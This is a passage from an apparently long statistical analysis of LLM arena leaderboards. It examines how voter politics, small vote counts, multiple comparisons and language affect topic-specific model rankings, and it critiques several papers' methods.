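| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
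| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

People preferred an answer that took their side over the balanced one by only 0.06, but they preferred the balanced one over an answer that took the other side by 0.21. The same model wrote all three kinds of answer, so differences between models can't explain these gaps.

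A one-sided answer therefore beats a balanced one only if enough voters share its view. If the chance of winning a vote rises in proportion to the gap in approval, about 78% of voters would have to share it. If every voter picks the answer that fits their side better, however small the difference, just over half would be enough.

Taking a position won slightly more than half of the 81 arena battles, though this evidence suggests it should lose with an evenly divided public. One possible reason is that arena voters write their own prompts. A loaded question reveals what the user thinks, and a model that takes a position may side with the user. Stray and colleagues' participants rated answers to other people's questions. The difference could also be due to chance, since the interval for the arena win rate extends down to 44%.

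Voters' politics can change the order of models even when the models give their default answers, without being told to take sides. Among raters on the liberal side, GPT-5.4 ranks first of the five models and Llama Maverick ties for second. Among those on the conservative side, GPT-5.4 ties for third and Llama Maverick ranks last. GPT-5.4 would have a higher average approval than Claude Opus 4.6 only if more than about two-thirds of the raters were on the liberal side.

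Outside political topics, the effect looks much smaller. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and Britain compare 28 models in conversations on topics the participants chose. On average, a model's rank within a political group differed from its overall rank by 1.5 places, and its rank within an age group differed by 2.8. In Britain, for example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55.

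Kimi K2's fall of 16 places is the largest among 53 models, so it is not directly comparable to the average of 1.5 places. Petrova and colleagues also used a statistical model that pulls each group's scores toward the overall scores, which shrinks the differences. But their result makes it unlikely that voters' politics greatly changes an arena's ranking across all topics. If voters' politics has a large effect, it should be on prompts where the answers themselves are political.

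### When one group dominates the vote

Jung and colleagues worry that an arena rewards models for agreeing with whichever group casts the most votes. Suppose two models write equally well, but on a disputed question one always argues for side A and the other for side B. Two-thirds of the voters favor A, and everyone votes for the answer they agree with. The model that argues for A wins 67% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives it a 120-point lead on that question. This lead is larger than the gap between first and hundredth place on Arena's overall board of November 2026. If the voters later split evenly, the lead disappears, although neither model has changed.

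Collecting more votes from the same people doesn't help, because it only shrinks the margin of error and makes the 120-point lead look more secure. Style control doesn't help either, because the two answers can have the same length and format.

A company that wants to climb the ranking would then have a reason to train its model toward the majority's views. As Jung and colleagues point out, it could also train the model to sound balanced or refuse only on topics known to be sensitive, so that similar questions get inconsistent treatment. Either way, people in the minority could get answers they consider worse while the model's score goes up.

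Something similar already happens with language. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on the pooled votes, but it left a significant performance gap for some groups. Researchers could find that gap because the data include each prompt's language. A similar gap between political groups would go unnoticed, since the public data don't include voters' politics.

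The two-thirds example is extreme, and current models seldom create the conditions for it. Both answers apparently took a position on only 19 of the 1,158 disputed prompts, and some of those pairs may have taken the same side. A balanced answer also appeals to both camps, which limits what a model can gain by siding with the larger one. But on abortion, people on the conservative side approved of the balanced answer 0.26 less than of one that argued their view, and some participants objected to any mention of the other side. An arena could measure how much voters' own positions affect their votes by asking a sample of voters for their position on the issue after they vote. Stray and colleagues asked their participants the same question before showing them an answer.

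## How far chance alone moves a rank in a small category

Models averaged about 32 decisive votes each on the political and historical disputes, where Kimi K2 fell 16 places. With 32 votes, a model that voters prefer exactly half of the time has about a 95% chance of winning between 11 and 21. Winning 21 instead of 11 would raise its score by 225 points, even though the model hadn't changed.

### The error in a score

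Suppose a model wins about half of its n decisive votes. The standard error of its win rate, which is the typical gap between the rate in a sample and the true rate, is then 0.5/√n. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into points:

- A win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points over the opponents.
- At p = 0.5, the slope of that curve is 1600/ln 10, or 695. One percentage point of win rate is therefore worth about 7 points.
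- The standard error of the score is 695 × 0.5/√n, or about 347/√n points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 681/√n points for n votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. The formula understates the margin when a model wins or loses most of its battles. MiniMax-M1's 138 wins and 30 losses in mathematics give a standard error of 35 points, while the formula implies 27.

Counting ties as half a win shrinks the scores and their errors in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how easy it is to tell two models apart. If 27.5% of votes are ties, as in the July 2025 sample, the margin for N votes, including ties, is about 580/√N. The table checks this formula against Arena's published margins, as IT之家 listed them in early September 2026.

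| Board and model | Votes | Margin by formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Muse Spark 1.2 | 935 | 19 | 20 |
| Coding, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,456 | 15 | 16 |
| Overall, Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,906 | 11 | 11 |
| Overall, Claude Fable 5 | 27,189 | 4 | 5 |
| Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 72,099 | 2 | 4 |

The formula works well for small vote counts, which are the ones that matter here. For large counts, its margins are too narrow, probably because it ignores the uncertainty in the style adjustment and in the other models' scores. That uncertainty doesn't shrink much when a single model collects more votes.

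### The error on political and historical disputes

With 32 decisive votes, a model's score has a standard error of 61 points and a 95% margin of 120 points either way. A model that truly wins half its votes could therefore look like one that wins a third or two-thirds.

The real margin is probably wider. The figure of 32 votes assumes that 27.5% of battles on disputes were ties, as in the whole sample. In three other sets of Arena votes, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that roughly 30–40% of battles were ties. If 40% of the battles on disputes were ties, each model would have 26 decisive votes and the margin would be 133 points.

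The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but five votes from one user arguing about Taiwan contain less information than five votes from five users. LMArena counted each session only once when it analyzed the topics of its prompts, for a similar reason. About 30% of votes in the sample are follow-ups, and if those added no information, the margin on the disputes would be about 145 points.

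Kimi K2 probably had fewer votes than average. With 20 answers to disputed prompts, it would have had 14 or 15 decisive votes. That gives a standard error of about 90 points and a margin of error of about 180, so it would be hard to tell from its record whether it was a very good model or a poor one.

### From points to places

How many places a 61-point error moves a model depends on how close together the models' scores are. Suppose the 53 true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 70 points. There would be 0.3 models per point in the middle of the table, so a 61-point error could move a model by up to 18 places. The usual shift is smaller because there are fewer models per point away from the middle and chance also spreads out the other 52 scores. Allowing for both, a model in the middle moves about 13 places when its score is off by one standard error, or 61 points.

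In LMArena's own fit to the July 2025 votes, only 37 points separate second place from tenth. That is less than one standard error on the disputes, so slight bad luck could drop a model from second place out of the top ten.

The same reasoning shows how much chance lowers the correlation between a category's ranking and the overall ranking. Suppose every model is exactly as good in the category as it is overall. The correlation between the true scores and the scores estimated from the category's votes is then

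spread / √(spread² + error²),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true scores and the error is the standard error of each estimate. With 50 decisive votes per model, the error is 49 points. A spread of 70 then gives a correlation of 0.82 between scores, or 0.81 between ranks. The table gives the rank correlation for several vote counts, along with the typical move for 53 models.

| Decisive votes per model | Standard error | Correlation, spread 70 | Typical move, spread 70 | Correlation, spread 110 | Typical move, spread 110 |
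|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61 | 0.74 | 11 places | 0.86 | 8 places |
| 50 | 49 | 0.81 | 10 places | 0.91 | 7 places |
| 70 | 42 | 0.85 | 8 places | 0.93 | 6 places |
| 200 | 25 | 0.94 | 5 places | 0.97 | 4 places |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.99 | 2 places | 0.99 | 2 places |

The table includes a spread of 110 because 70 may be too low. Jung and colleagues found three categories whose rankings correlate above 0.93 with the overall one. An average category in their map has about 70 decisive votes per model, and with a spread of 70, chance would usually limit its correlation to about 0.85. If those three categories are of average size, a spread of about 110 fits their correlations better.

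With either spread, a correlation of 0.85 or 0.90 is weak evidence that a topic favors different models. Chance may account for much of the movement in the 47 categories whose correlations fall between the three highest and the three lowest.

The lowest correlations are harder to explain by chance alone. Chance would produce the 0.60 correlation for Data Processing & Analysis if the category had about 15 decisive votes per model with a spread of 70, or 6 with a spread of 110. Fifteen votes per model would make the category a fifth of the average size. Web Frontend, at 0.70, would need 26 or fewer votes per model, which is unlikely in a sample with so many programming prompts. The rankings in these two categories therefore probably differ from the overall ranking by more than chance.

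A simple simulation would show, for each category, how low the correlation can go when the topic makes no difference. It would draw as many votes as the category has, but at random from all topics, rank the models on them, and repeat this a thousand times. Jung and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### The largest fall among 53 models

Kimi K2 fell further than any other model, but some model would have the largest fall even if only chance moved the ranks. Among 53 chance movements, the largest fall averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 7 places is enough to produce a largest fall of 16.

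With 32 decisive votes per model, ranks typically move 8 to 11 places, so chance alone should produce a largest fall of roughly 18 to 25 places. A largest fall of 16 places is, if anything, slightly smaller than expected from chance.

If the typical movement is 8 places, a model picked in advance has about a 2% chance of falling 16 places or more. The chance that at least one model falls that far is more than 50%, even though the bottom 16 models cannot.

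Chance could also move Kimi K2 more easily than an average model, since it probably had fewer votes. With a spread of 110, falling 16 places from the middle of the table takes an error of about 107 points. If Kimi K2 had 14 or 15 decisive votes, that is 1.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a fall this large about one time in eight. Voters may still have disliked its answers, but with this few votes, at least one model would more often than not fall this far even if every model did exactly as well on disputes as on everything else.

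The model with the largest fall in rank would probably fall much less in a second sample of votes. It is likely to be somewhat weak on the topic and also to have been unlucky in the first sample, and the bad luck won't carry over to new votes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose models' true scores on disputes differ from their overall scores with a standard deviation of 30 points, and chance adds an error of 61 points. Real differences then make up 30²/(30² + 61²), or about a fifth, of the variance in the observed differences. A model that scored 100 points below its overall level in the first sample should score only about 20 points below it in the next. With an error of 90 points, as Kimi K2 may have had, the expected drop is 10 points. Partial pooling makes this correction in advance by pulling scores based on few votes toward the overall score.

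Chance has likely raised the scores of the models at the top of a small board, so those scores will tend to fall as more votes come in. When Arena changed its vote filters in January 2026, it warned that scores could shift more for models and boards with fewer votes.

### Thousands of comparisons

Chance also produces false specialties when many pairings of a model with a category are tested. Even if no model had a specialty, about 140 of the 2,809 pairings would pass the usual 95% test (a z-score beyond ±1.96).

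The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, each comparison then needs a z-score of about 4.3. MiniMax-M1's result in mathematics is well above that threshold, with a z-score above 8. With 168 decisive votes, this implies that the model won no more than about 51% of its votes elsewhere. Its score was therefore roughly 260 points higher in mathematics than in other topics, with a margin of error of about 70.

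The 400 clusters produce 21,200 comparisons, which raises the threshold to about 4.7. MiniMax-M1's 95% win rate in algebra passes with a z-score of 5.43, but its 92% win rate in advanced number theory falls short with a z-score of 4.16. These win rates and z-scores imply only about 38 decisive votes in algebra and 26 in number theory.

Missing the threshold gives little reason to doubt MiniMax-M1's ability in number theory. The threshold protects against picking the luckiest of 21,200 records, but the model had already proved strong in mathematics as a whole. Someone who checked only its mathematics clusters could use a lower threshold.

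A model can also win every vote in a small cluster by luck. In an average cluster, each model has about nine decisive votes, and a model with an even chance of winning each vote will win all nine about once in 512 tries. If all the models were equally good, about 40 of the 21,200 records would still be perfect. One of the ten people who tried Jung and colleagues' ranking tool found that Kimi had won 100% of its votes in a mathematics education category, but ignored the result because the sample was small.

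If a model beats every opponent, the Bradley-Terry fit also gives it an infinite score, because raising the score always makes the recorded wins more likely (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The same problem arises when a group of models never loses to any model outside the group. The operator then has to add a prior assumption about the scores, which can largely determine where those models rank.

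The threshold is lower when an analyst chooses the question in advance. In their study of the French arena, Zilinskas and colleagues treated the changes in models' ratings as one family of tests and corrected for it separately from their tests of formatting. An analyst who had planned to look only at political disputes would have 53 comparisons and need a z-score of about 3.3. At that threshold, a model that usually wins half of its votes would show a clear weakness only if it won 6 or fewer out of 32.

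### Rank intervals built from pairs of models

The thresholds above test whether a model's win rate changes with the topic. A rank interval depends instead on which rivals are clearly better than the model and which are clearly worse.

Arena judges whether two models differ by checking whether their score intervals overlap, which can hide a clear difference. Suppose two models each have a margin of error of 10 points, and one leads by 15. Their intervals overlap, so Arena's rank spread allows for either order. But if the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is only √2 × 10, or about 14 points, which is smaller than the lead.

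Testing many pairs makes false alarms more likely, however, and Arena's rule doesn't adjust for the number of rivals. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that intervals built from separate scores can be too wide or can miss the true rank too often. Their alternative works directly with the differences between models:

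1. Fit the scores and estimate the difference between the model and each rival, with a standard error for each difference.
2. Simulate the errors in all of these differences together many times, and record the largest one each time, measured in standard errors.
3. Take the value that the largest error stays below in 95% of the simulations. Use it in place of 1.96 to set the margin on every difference.
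4. Count the rivals that are clearly better. The model's best possible rank is one more than that number.
5. Count the rivals that are clearly worse. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus that number.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) builds rank intervals for benchmarks in a similar way, by testing every pair of models in both directions. With 53 models, that takes 2,756 tests.

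On the disputed prompts, even a lenient version of this method would leave the ranking almost completely undetermined. The difference between two models with 32 decisive votes each has a margin of error of 170 points. With a spread of 110 points, a model in the middle of the table would have a rank interval from about 6th to 48th. Correcting for comparisons with 52 rivals would widen that interval to nearly the whole table.

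### What ten models' intervals show

Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied their method to ten models from the July 2025 sample. They used ten tags that Arena attaches to prompts, such as Code, Math and Specificity (for prompts with specific requirements). The method gives each model a baseline score and an adjustment for every tag. The table shows some of their results for prompts that have a single tag, with the 95% rank interval in brackets.

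| Model | Code | Math | Creativity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 4 (1–7) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) |

Alibaba's Qwen-Max has the most striking drop. It ranks 4th when a prompt has no tags, with an interval of 1 to 8, and last on Specificity, with an interval of 6 to 10. The intervals overlap, so on their own they don't rule out that its rank is the same in both cases, at 6th, 7th or 8th. Grok-4 rises from 3rd to 1st on Specificity, and its interval narrows to 1st place alone.

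Most of the other results are much less certain. Of the 100 intervals for single tags, 77 cover at least six of the ten places, and only two cover just one. The method has little data for the 99 separate quantities it has to estimate. The ten models had about 3,200 decisive votes among them, if they met each other as often as other pairs did.

Each interval is adjusted for the comparisons with nine rivals, but not for the other 99 intervals, so about five of the 100 should miss the true rank. A reader who picks out the most striking interval risks mistaking chance for a real difference, as with the largest fall among 53 models.

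The results also depend on an additive model, in which each tag has the same effect whatever other tags a prompt has. For example, a prompt asking for brand names that combine Lego and résumé building has the tags Domain Knowledge, Specificity and Technical Accuracy, and the model adds the three adjustments together. A ranking for Specificity alone describes prompts that have only that tag, and these may be uncommon.

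A model's rank on a combination of tags can differ greatly from its ranks on the individual tags. Grok-4 ranks first on Domain Knowledge and fifth on Code, but last on a combination of six tags, including those two, meant to represent complex coding. Its interval there is 10 to 10. Qwen-Max ranks second on the same combination, with an interval of 1 to 3. These narrow intervals are reliable only if the tags' effects add up, because they account for uncertainty in the votes but not for error in that assumption.

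In a simpler example, Avelar Menendez and colleagues also ranked five older models on about 55,000 earlier votes, letting each model's score change steadily with prompt length. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens, first, second and last place were certain. Above 1,127 tokens, all five models had rank intervals from 1 to 5, so the votes could not establish their order.

### How many votes a topic ranking needs

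Confirming a large fall in one model doesn't take many votes. If Kimi K2 really is 107 points weaker on disputes, about 80 new decisive votes would give an 80% chance of detecting it. So few votes are enough only because the question is now fixed in advance, so the test doesn't need a correction for testing 53 models.

Detecting small differences between models takes far more votes, even when the two models meet directly. In *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs*, Arvan examined 321 early battles between GPT-4 and Claude v1. GPT-4 won 37%, Claude won 30%, and the rest were ties. Arvan reported a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027), but the test counted every battle twice, once for each model, as if these were separate observations. Counting each battle once gives a p-value of about 0.12. GPT-4's lead is then 37 rating points, plus or minus 46.

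A model's rank interval can be wide even with many votes if other models have similar scores. On 10 June 2026, Arena (2026) listed a model from Moonshot in 93rd place overall, with 27,639 votes, a margin of 5 points and a rank interval from 76 to 109.

A model needs about 1,160 decisive votes in a category for a margin of error of 20 points either way, and about 4,600 for a margin of 10. Giving all 53 models 4,600 decisive votes each on political and historical disputes would take about 168,000 battles on those prompts, which is more than the July 2025 sample contains and about 145 times as many as Jung and colleagues had.

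## Whether topic rankings predict new votes

There are too few votes on political and historical disputes to determine any single model's rank, but votes like these can still show whether a topic changes the order of the models at all. If it does, a ranking fitted on votes from that topic should predict new votes on it better than the overall ranking does. To test this, a researcher sets aside some votes before fitting and uses these held-out votes only to check predictions.

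For mathematics, a researcher could set aside a random fifth of the votes, fit one ranking on the remaining mathematics votes and another on the remaining votes from all topics, and compare the probabilities that the two rankings gave to the actual winners of the set-aside votes. The usual measure is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the votes. Lower is better, and a ranking that gives every model a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.693. A prediction of 90% has a log loss of 0.105 when it is right and 2.303 when it is wrong, so a ranking that exaggerates the gaps between models does badly on new votes.

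### Why fit to the same votes proves little

A ranking fitted to a topic's votes will match those votes at least as well as the overall ranking does, even if the topic makes no difference. This is because fitting chooses the scores that best match the votes, including their random variation.

On average, each free parameter lowers the total log loss on the votes used to fit it by about half a unit through luck alone. A ranking of 53 models has 52 free parameters, so luck lowers the total by about 26 units. An average mid-level category in Jung and colleagues' map has about 1,900 decisive votes, so a separate ranking for it would look better than the overall one by about 0.014 per vote. On new votes, the same ranking would do about 0.014 per vote worse than the overall one, because the chance patterns it fitted would not repeat.

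Real topic effects have to make up for that loss. If the models' true scores on a topic differ from their overall scores with a standard deviation of 25 points, knowing those differences exactly would lower the log loss by only about 0.005 per vote. In an average category, then, a separate topic ranking would predict new votes worse than the overall ranking, even though the topic effects are real.

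As a rule, a separate ranking for a topic predicts new votes on that topic better than the overall ranking only when the standard error of its scores is smaller than the standard deviation of the true topic effects. If that standard deviation is 25 points, the standard error formula for small categories gives a break-even point of about 190 decisive votes per model. With 53 models, that is about 7,000 judgments in the category, including ties.

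Most published topic results do not include a test on new votes. Zilinskas and colleagues raised their formatting model's accuracy from 63.5% to 64.2% by adding length and language features, but they point out that the gain does not measure performance on new votes. Avelar Menendez and colleagues state that predictive accuracy was not their aim. Their tag model uses about 3,200 decisive votes to estimate 90 more parameters than a single ranking of the same ten models would need. To predict new votes better than the single ranking, the tags would have to change the gap between two models by about 58 points on a typical prompt. They may do so for Grok-4 and Qwen-Max, but a change that large seems unlikely for an average pair.

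### Partial pooling

A researcher doesn't have to choose between the overall ranking and a separate one. Partial pooling starts from each model's overall score and adds only part of the difference observed in the topic. The best part to add is the share that should survive regression to the mean,

effect² / (effect² + error²),

where "effect" is the standard deviation of the true topic effects and "error" is the standard error of a topic score.

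If the effect is 25 points and the error is 61 points, as it is with 32 decisive votes per model, the share is 625/(625 + 3,721), or 14%. A model that scored 100 points below its overall level on the topic would then have an estimated drop of 14 points. The 95% margin on that estimate is 45 points either way, so the model could be better on the topic than overall.

The table shows the estimated drop for a model that scored 100 points lower in the topic.

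| Decisive votes per model | Standard error | Estimated drop, effects of 25 points | Estimated drop, effects of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61 | 14 | 40 |
| 70 | 41 | 27 | 59 |
| 200 | 25 | 51 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 84 | 95 |

The answer depends heavily on the assumed size of the effects, which has to be estimated from the data. The observed differences contain both true effects and error, and the variances of the two add. If the error has a standard deviation of 61 points and the true effects have one of 25, the observed differences will have a standard deviation of 66 points, compared with 61 if there were no true effects. But with 53 models, the standard error of that standard deviation is about 6.5 points, so a single small category is not enough to distinguish effects of 25 points from none. Estimating the size of the effects requires combining many categories.

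If the assumed size of the topic effects is about right, partial pooling should predict new votes at least as well as the overall ranking. In an average category with effects of 25 points, it would achieve about a quarter of the possible improvement in log loss, while a separate ranking for the category would make predictions worse. Held-out tests of topic rankings should therefore use pooled scores. Otherwise a researcher with too few votes may wrongly conclude that topics don't matter.

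Partial pooling pulls each model toward its own overall level, so it also avoids the problem with pulling all models toward a common average, as Jung and colleagues' Beta-Binomial smoothing normally does.

### A ranking for every prompt

A researcher can also train a program to predict the vote from the text of the prompt, without fixed categories. An early attempt, the blog post *predictive human preference* (2024), compared a toy predictor with Chatbot Arena's fixed ranking as the baseline. Given the question "What's the best way to cluster text embeddings?", the predictor estimated which answer people would prefer for every pair of models.

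*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick et al., February 2025) developed the idea into a full method. It trains a language model to read a prompt and output a score for every model in the arena. These scores go into the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, but they vary with the prompt.

For every recorded vote, the training procedure feeds the prompt to the language model, computes each competing model's chance of winning from the two scores, and adjusts the language model to raise the actual winner's chance. If each competing model's score were the same for every prompt, the result would be the ordinary overall ranking. Much as in partial pooling, the scores for a prompt about a rare subject draw on votes on similar prompts, so no topic needs thousands of votes of its own.

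On Chatbot Arena data, the method captured differences between models better than the averaged leaderboard did. Its predictions also improved with scale along a power law, as language models do with more data and computation. This steady improvement would be surprising if the prompt made no difference, because there would be little to learn beyond the overall ranking.

The most convincing result comes from a router, a system that passes each prompt to the model with the best predicted score. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues' router took first place on Chatbot Arena, based on votes cast after it was trained. If the models had ranked the same on every prompt, the router would have sent them all to one model and could at best have tied with it.

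Suppose five models are equally strong overall and have topic effects with a standard deviation of 25 points. If those effects were known exactly, a router that picked the best of the five for each topic would gain about 29 points. That would be enough to take first place on many of Arena's past boards, so a router could rank first even if topic effects are fairly modest.

According to NVIDIA, LMArena later trained a production-scale version of the method in four days on NVIDIA's hardware, with routing that picks the best model within a user's budget. This suggests that LMArena found the method useful, but it isn't evidence of how well the new version predicts votes.

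These results are good evidence that the prompt affects which model wins, but weaker evidence about topics, because a prompt also has a language, a length and a level of difficulty, and the language model can use all of them.

### Language against topic

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that language matters more than topic, in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They used the July 2025 sample, with 52 models, 116 languages, 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties. They fitted an overall ranking and separate ones for each language, each language family, each of Arena's ten task tags, and each combination of a task tag with a language or family. After leaving out groups with fewer than 50 votes, they had 389 rankings.

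The task rankings predicted the votes in their own groups about as poorly as the overall ranking did. The language rankings appeared to distinguish between models far better, with higher probabilities for the actual winners and a much wider range of scores. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. Grok-4, third overall, came 52nd and last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

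Moondra and colleagues conclude that language drives most of the disagreement among voters. But they scored every ranking on the same votes they used to fit it, and the language groups are often tiny. In a group of 50 votes, each of the 52 models appears about twice on average. A Bradley-Terry fit contradicts a vote only if the votes form a loop, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, or if voters disagree about the same pair of models. Even if all 50 votes were random, they would contain few loops, so a ranking could match most of them with near certainty.

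Such a ranking can rest on very few votes. In one of their examples, on creative writing in Italian, one vote favored a Llama 4 model over GPT-4.1 mini and another favored o3 over an Amazon model. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, but the fit still ranked all four.

Chance also widens the range of scores in small groups. Overall, 277 points separate the first of the 52 models from the last. The next table assumes that each model is exactly as good in every group as it is overall.

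| Decisive votes in the group | Votes per model | Standard error | Expected gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,900 | 8 | 280 |
| 5,000 | 190 | 25 | 300 |
| 500 | 19 | 79 | 450 |
| 200 | 8 | 125 | 630 |

With fewer than 200 votes, some models will win or lose every battle, and their fitted scores will diverge toward plus or minus infinity. This probably explains the widest ranges in the paper. Moondra and colleagues report that grouping by language makes the range about a hundred times wider. A hundred times 277 points would put the odds of the top model beating the bottom one at 10 to the power of 69 to 1, which is too lopsided to reflect real preferences.

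Grok-4's last place may have the same cause. The model came out on 9 July 2025 and the sample ends on 25 July, so it had little time to collect votes in Arabic, let alone Hausa. If it lost the few battles it had, the fit would put it last even if its Arabic was good. Moondra and colleagues don't report how many votes it got in this language family.

The paper also includes random groups for comparison, and their range was much narrower than that of the language groups. This would be a good control if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give their size. The task groups can't serve as the control either, because ten tags divide the sample into much larger groups than 116 languages do. A prompt can also have several tags, so the task rankings share many votes with one another and with the overall ranking.

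In the paper's check on group size, which covered languages with at least 100 votes, the overall ranking predicted votes about equally well in large and small languages. The check did not test the rankings fitted to single languages, which are the ones in doubt.

Language may still matter a lot. Models differ in how well they write Arabic or Thai, and the earlier analysis of four language groups on Arena found a sizable gap for some of them. A fair comparison with topics would use groups of equal size and test how well each ranking predicts held-out votes. It could draw 5,000 votes in German, 5,000 English votes on coding and 5,000 votes at random, then compare how much each group's pooled ranking improves on the overall one.

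### How bad is the overall ranking?

Moondra and colleagues also argue that the overall ranking is nearly useless for predicting single votes. Part of their argument relies on a conversion error. Their table lists a 53% chance of winning for a model with a 50-point lead, while the standard scale gives 57%. The table uses powers of e, although the paper defines its scores with powers of ten.

The scores themselves appear to be on the standard scale, so the error in the conversion table probably didn't affect the paper's other results. Fourth and tenth place are 21 points apart in the paper and 18 points apart in LMArena's own ranking of the same votes. The paper also reports that the overall ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in about a tenth of the votes. That would be impossible if the conversion table were right, because even the 277 points between first and last would mean only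 a 67% chance of winning.

It did affect the claim that the top 50 models are "statistically indistinguishable", with win chances of at most 53%. The 50-point gap behind that claim comes from Arena's live board in May 2026. In the votes that Moondra and colleagues analyzed, first and 50th place are 268 points apart, which gives the first-place model an 82% chance of beating the 50th. Even a 50-point gap gives the higher-ranked model a 57% chance, and about 390 direct votes would usually be enough to distinguish that from 50%.

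They also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another voter preferred the other model of the same pair. Close contests produce this much cancellation, so the figure does not by itself show that the public is deeply divided. If one model wins 64% of its battles against another, 36 of every 100 votes go against it and cancel 36 of the votes for it, so 72 votes cancel out. The same would happen if all voters had identical tastes and the quality of the answers varied from prompt to prompt.

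The ranking seldom gives a model a 70% chance of winning, because that requires a 147-point lead and Arena tends to pair models of similar strength. This isn't a flaw, since a well-calibrated ranking should give probabilities near 50% when models are evenly matched.

### Five rankings instead of one

As an alternative, Moondra and colleagues propose a small set of rankings. A vote is covered if at least one ranking in the set gave the winner a high enough chance of winning. They search the 389 rankings for the smallest set that covers most votes. Five rankings cover 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking.

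The method can cover most votes even when the rankings predict nothing, because it picks the ranking for each vote after seeing who won. Suppose voters tossed coins and there were five unrelated rankings, each very confident about every pair. Each ranking would have an even chance of favoring the winner, and all five would miss on average once in 32 votes, so together they would cover about 97% of votes. Two rankings would cover every vote if one were the reverse of the other.

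The rankings the search selected fit this explanation. For a required chance of 65%, one selected set consists of the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian prompts that need domain knowledge. None of these five rankings includes an English vote, although about half of the prompts in the sample are in English. They probably cover English votes because their scores are extreme and their orders differ.

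Moondra and colleagues also report that a set of six well-chosen models covers twice as many votes as the top six models in the overall ranking. They extrapolate from the same 389 rankings to judge whether voters would have liked models they never saw, so this result has the same weakness.

A set of rankings could still be useful, for example to represent minorities of voters, as *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) attempts. But it counts as a better predictor of votes only if we choose which ranking to use based on something known before the vote, such as the language of the prompt.

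### Topic strengths that related models share

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) provides better evidence for topic effects, although it is about a different subject. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues found that votes between related models are more lopsided than the models' scores imply. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

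To see whether topics could explain this, they sorted the prompts of the July 2025 sample into 20 clusters by the words in each prompt. Each cluster has between 589 and 37,478 decisive votes. They gave every model an overall score and an adjustment for each cluster, and penalized large adjustments, which is a form of partial pooling. Their penalty amounts to assuming that topic effects have a standard deviation of about 39 points.

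The topic scores did not explain the lopsided votes. For two versions of the same model, the gap in log-odds was 1.24 times as large as the scores implied when topic scores were left out, and 1.46 times as large when they were included.

Bakshi and colleagues report no held-out test of the topic scores, so whether they improve prediction is unknown. Held-out tests of other corrections suggest that any gain would be small. Flexible models that learned from the votes alone which pairs were unusual lowered the log loss by at most 0.0002 per vote. They did worse than plain Bradley-Terry scores on pairs of models absent from the training votes. A six-parameter correction based on which models are related lowered the log loss by about 0.001 on random held-out votes from 2023 and 2024. The log loss before correction was about 1.05, which is above 0.693, the loss from giving two outcomes equal odds,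 because these tests also predict ties.

Comparing models' topic profiles gives a more useful result. Bakshi and colleagues built each profile by calculating how far a model's wins in each of the 20 clusters were above or below what the overall ranking predicted. They then correlated the profiles of pairs of models, leaving out battles between the two. The correlation was 0.34 higher for two versions of the same model than for unrelated models. It was 0.12 higher for different sizes from one generation and 0.15 higher for other models from the same company.

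This pattern is very unlikely to be luck, because the two profiles come from different battles. If one version of a model does well on a cluster and the next version does too, the strength is probably real. The analysis covers only models with at least 1,000 decisive votes and doesn't give the size of the effects in points.

Some clusters may also be based on language rather than topic, because an algorithm that groups prompts by shared words will tend to put Russian prompts together, whatever they are about. The shared profiles may therefore partly reflect which languages a company's models handle well. Repeating the analysis on English prompts alone would show whether they do.

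### A split-half check on the political prompts

The same idea works within a single topic, by comparing a model with itself. Anyone with the public votes could run the following check on the political and historical disputes:

1. Collect the disputed prompts, using Jung and colleagues' labels or a new round of labelling.
2. Split the votes on them into two random halves. Keep all votes from one session in the same half, so that one user's taste can't appear in both.
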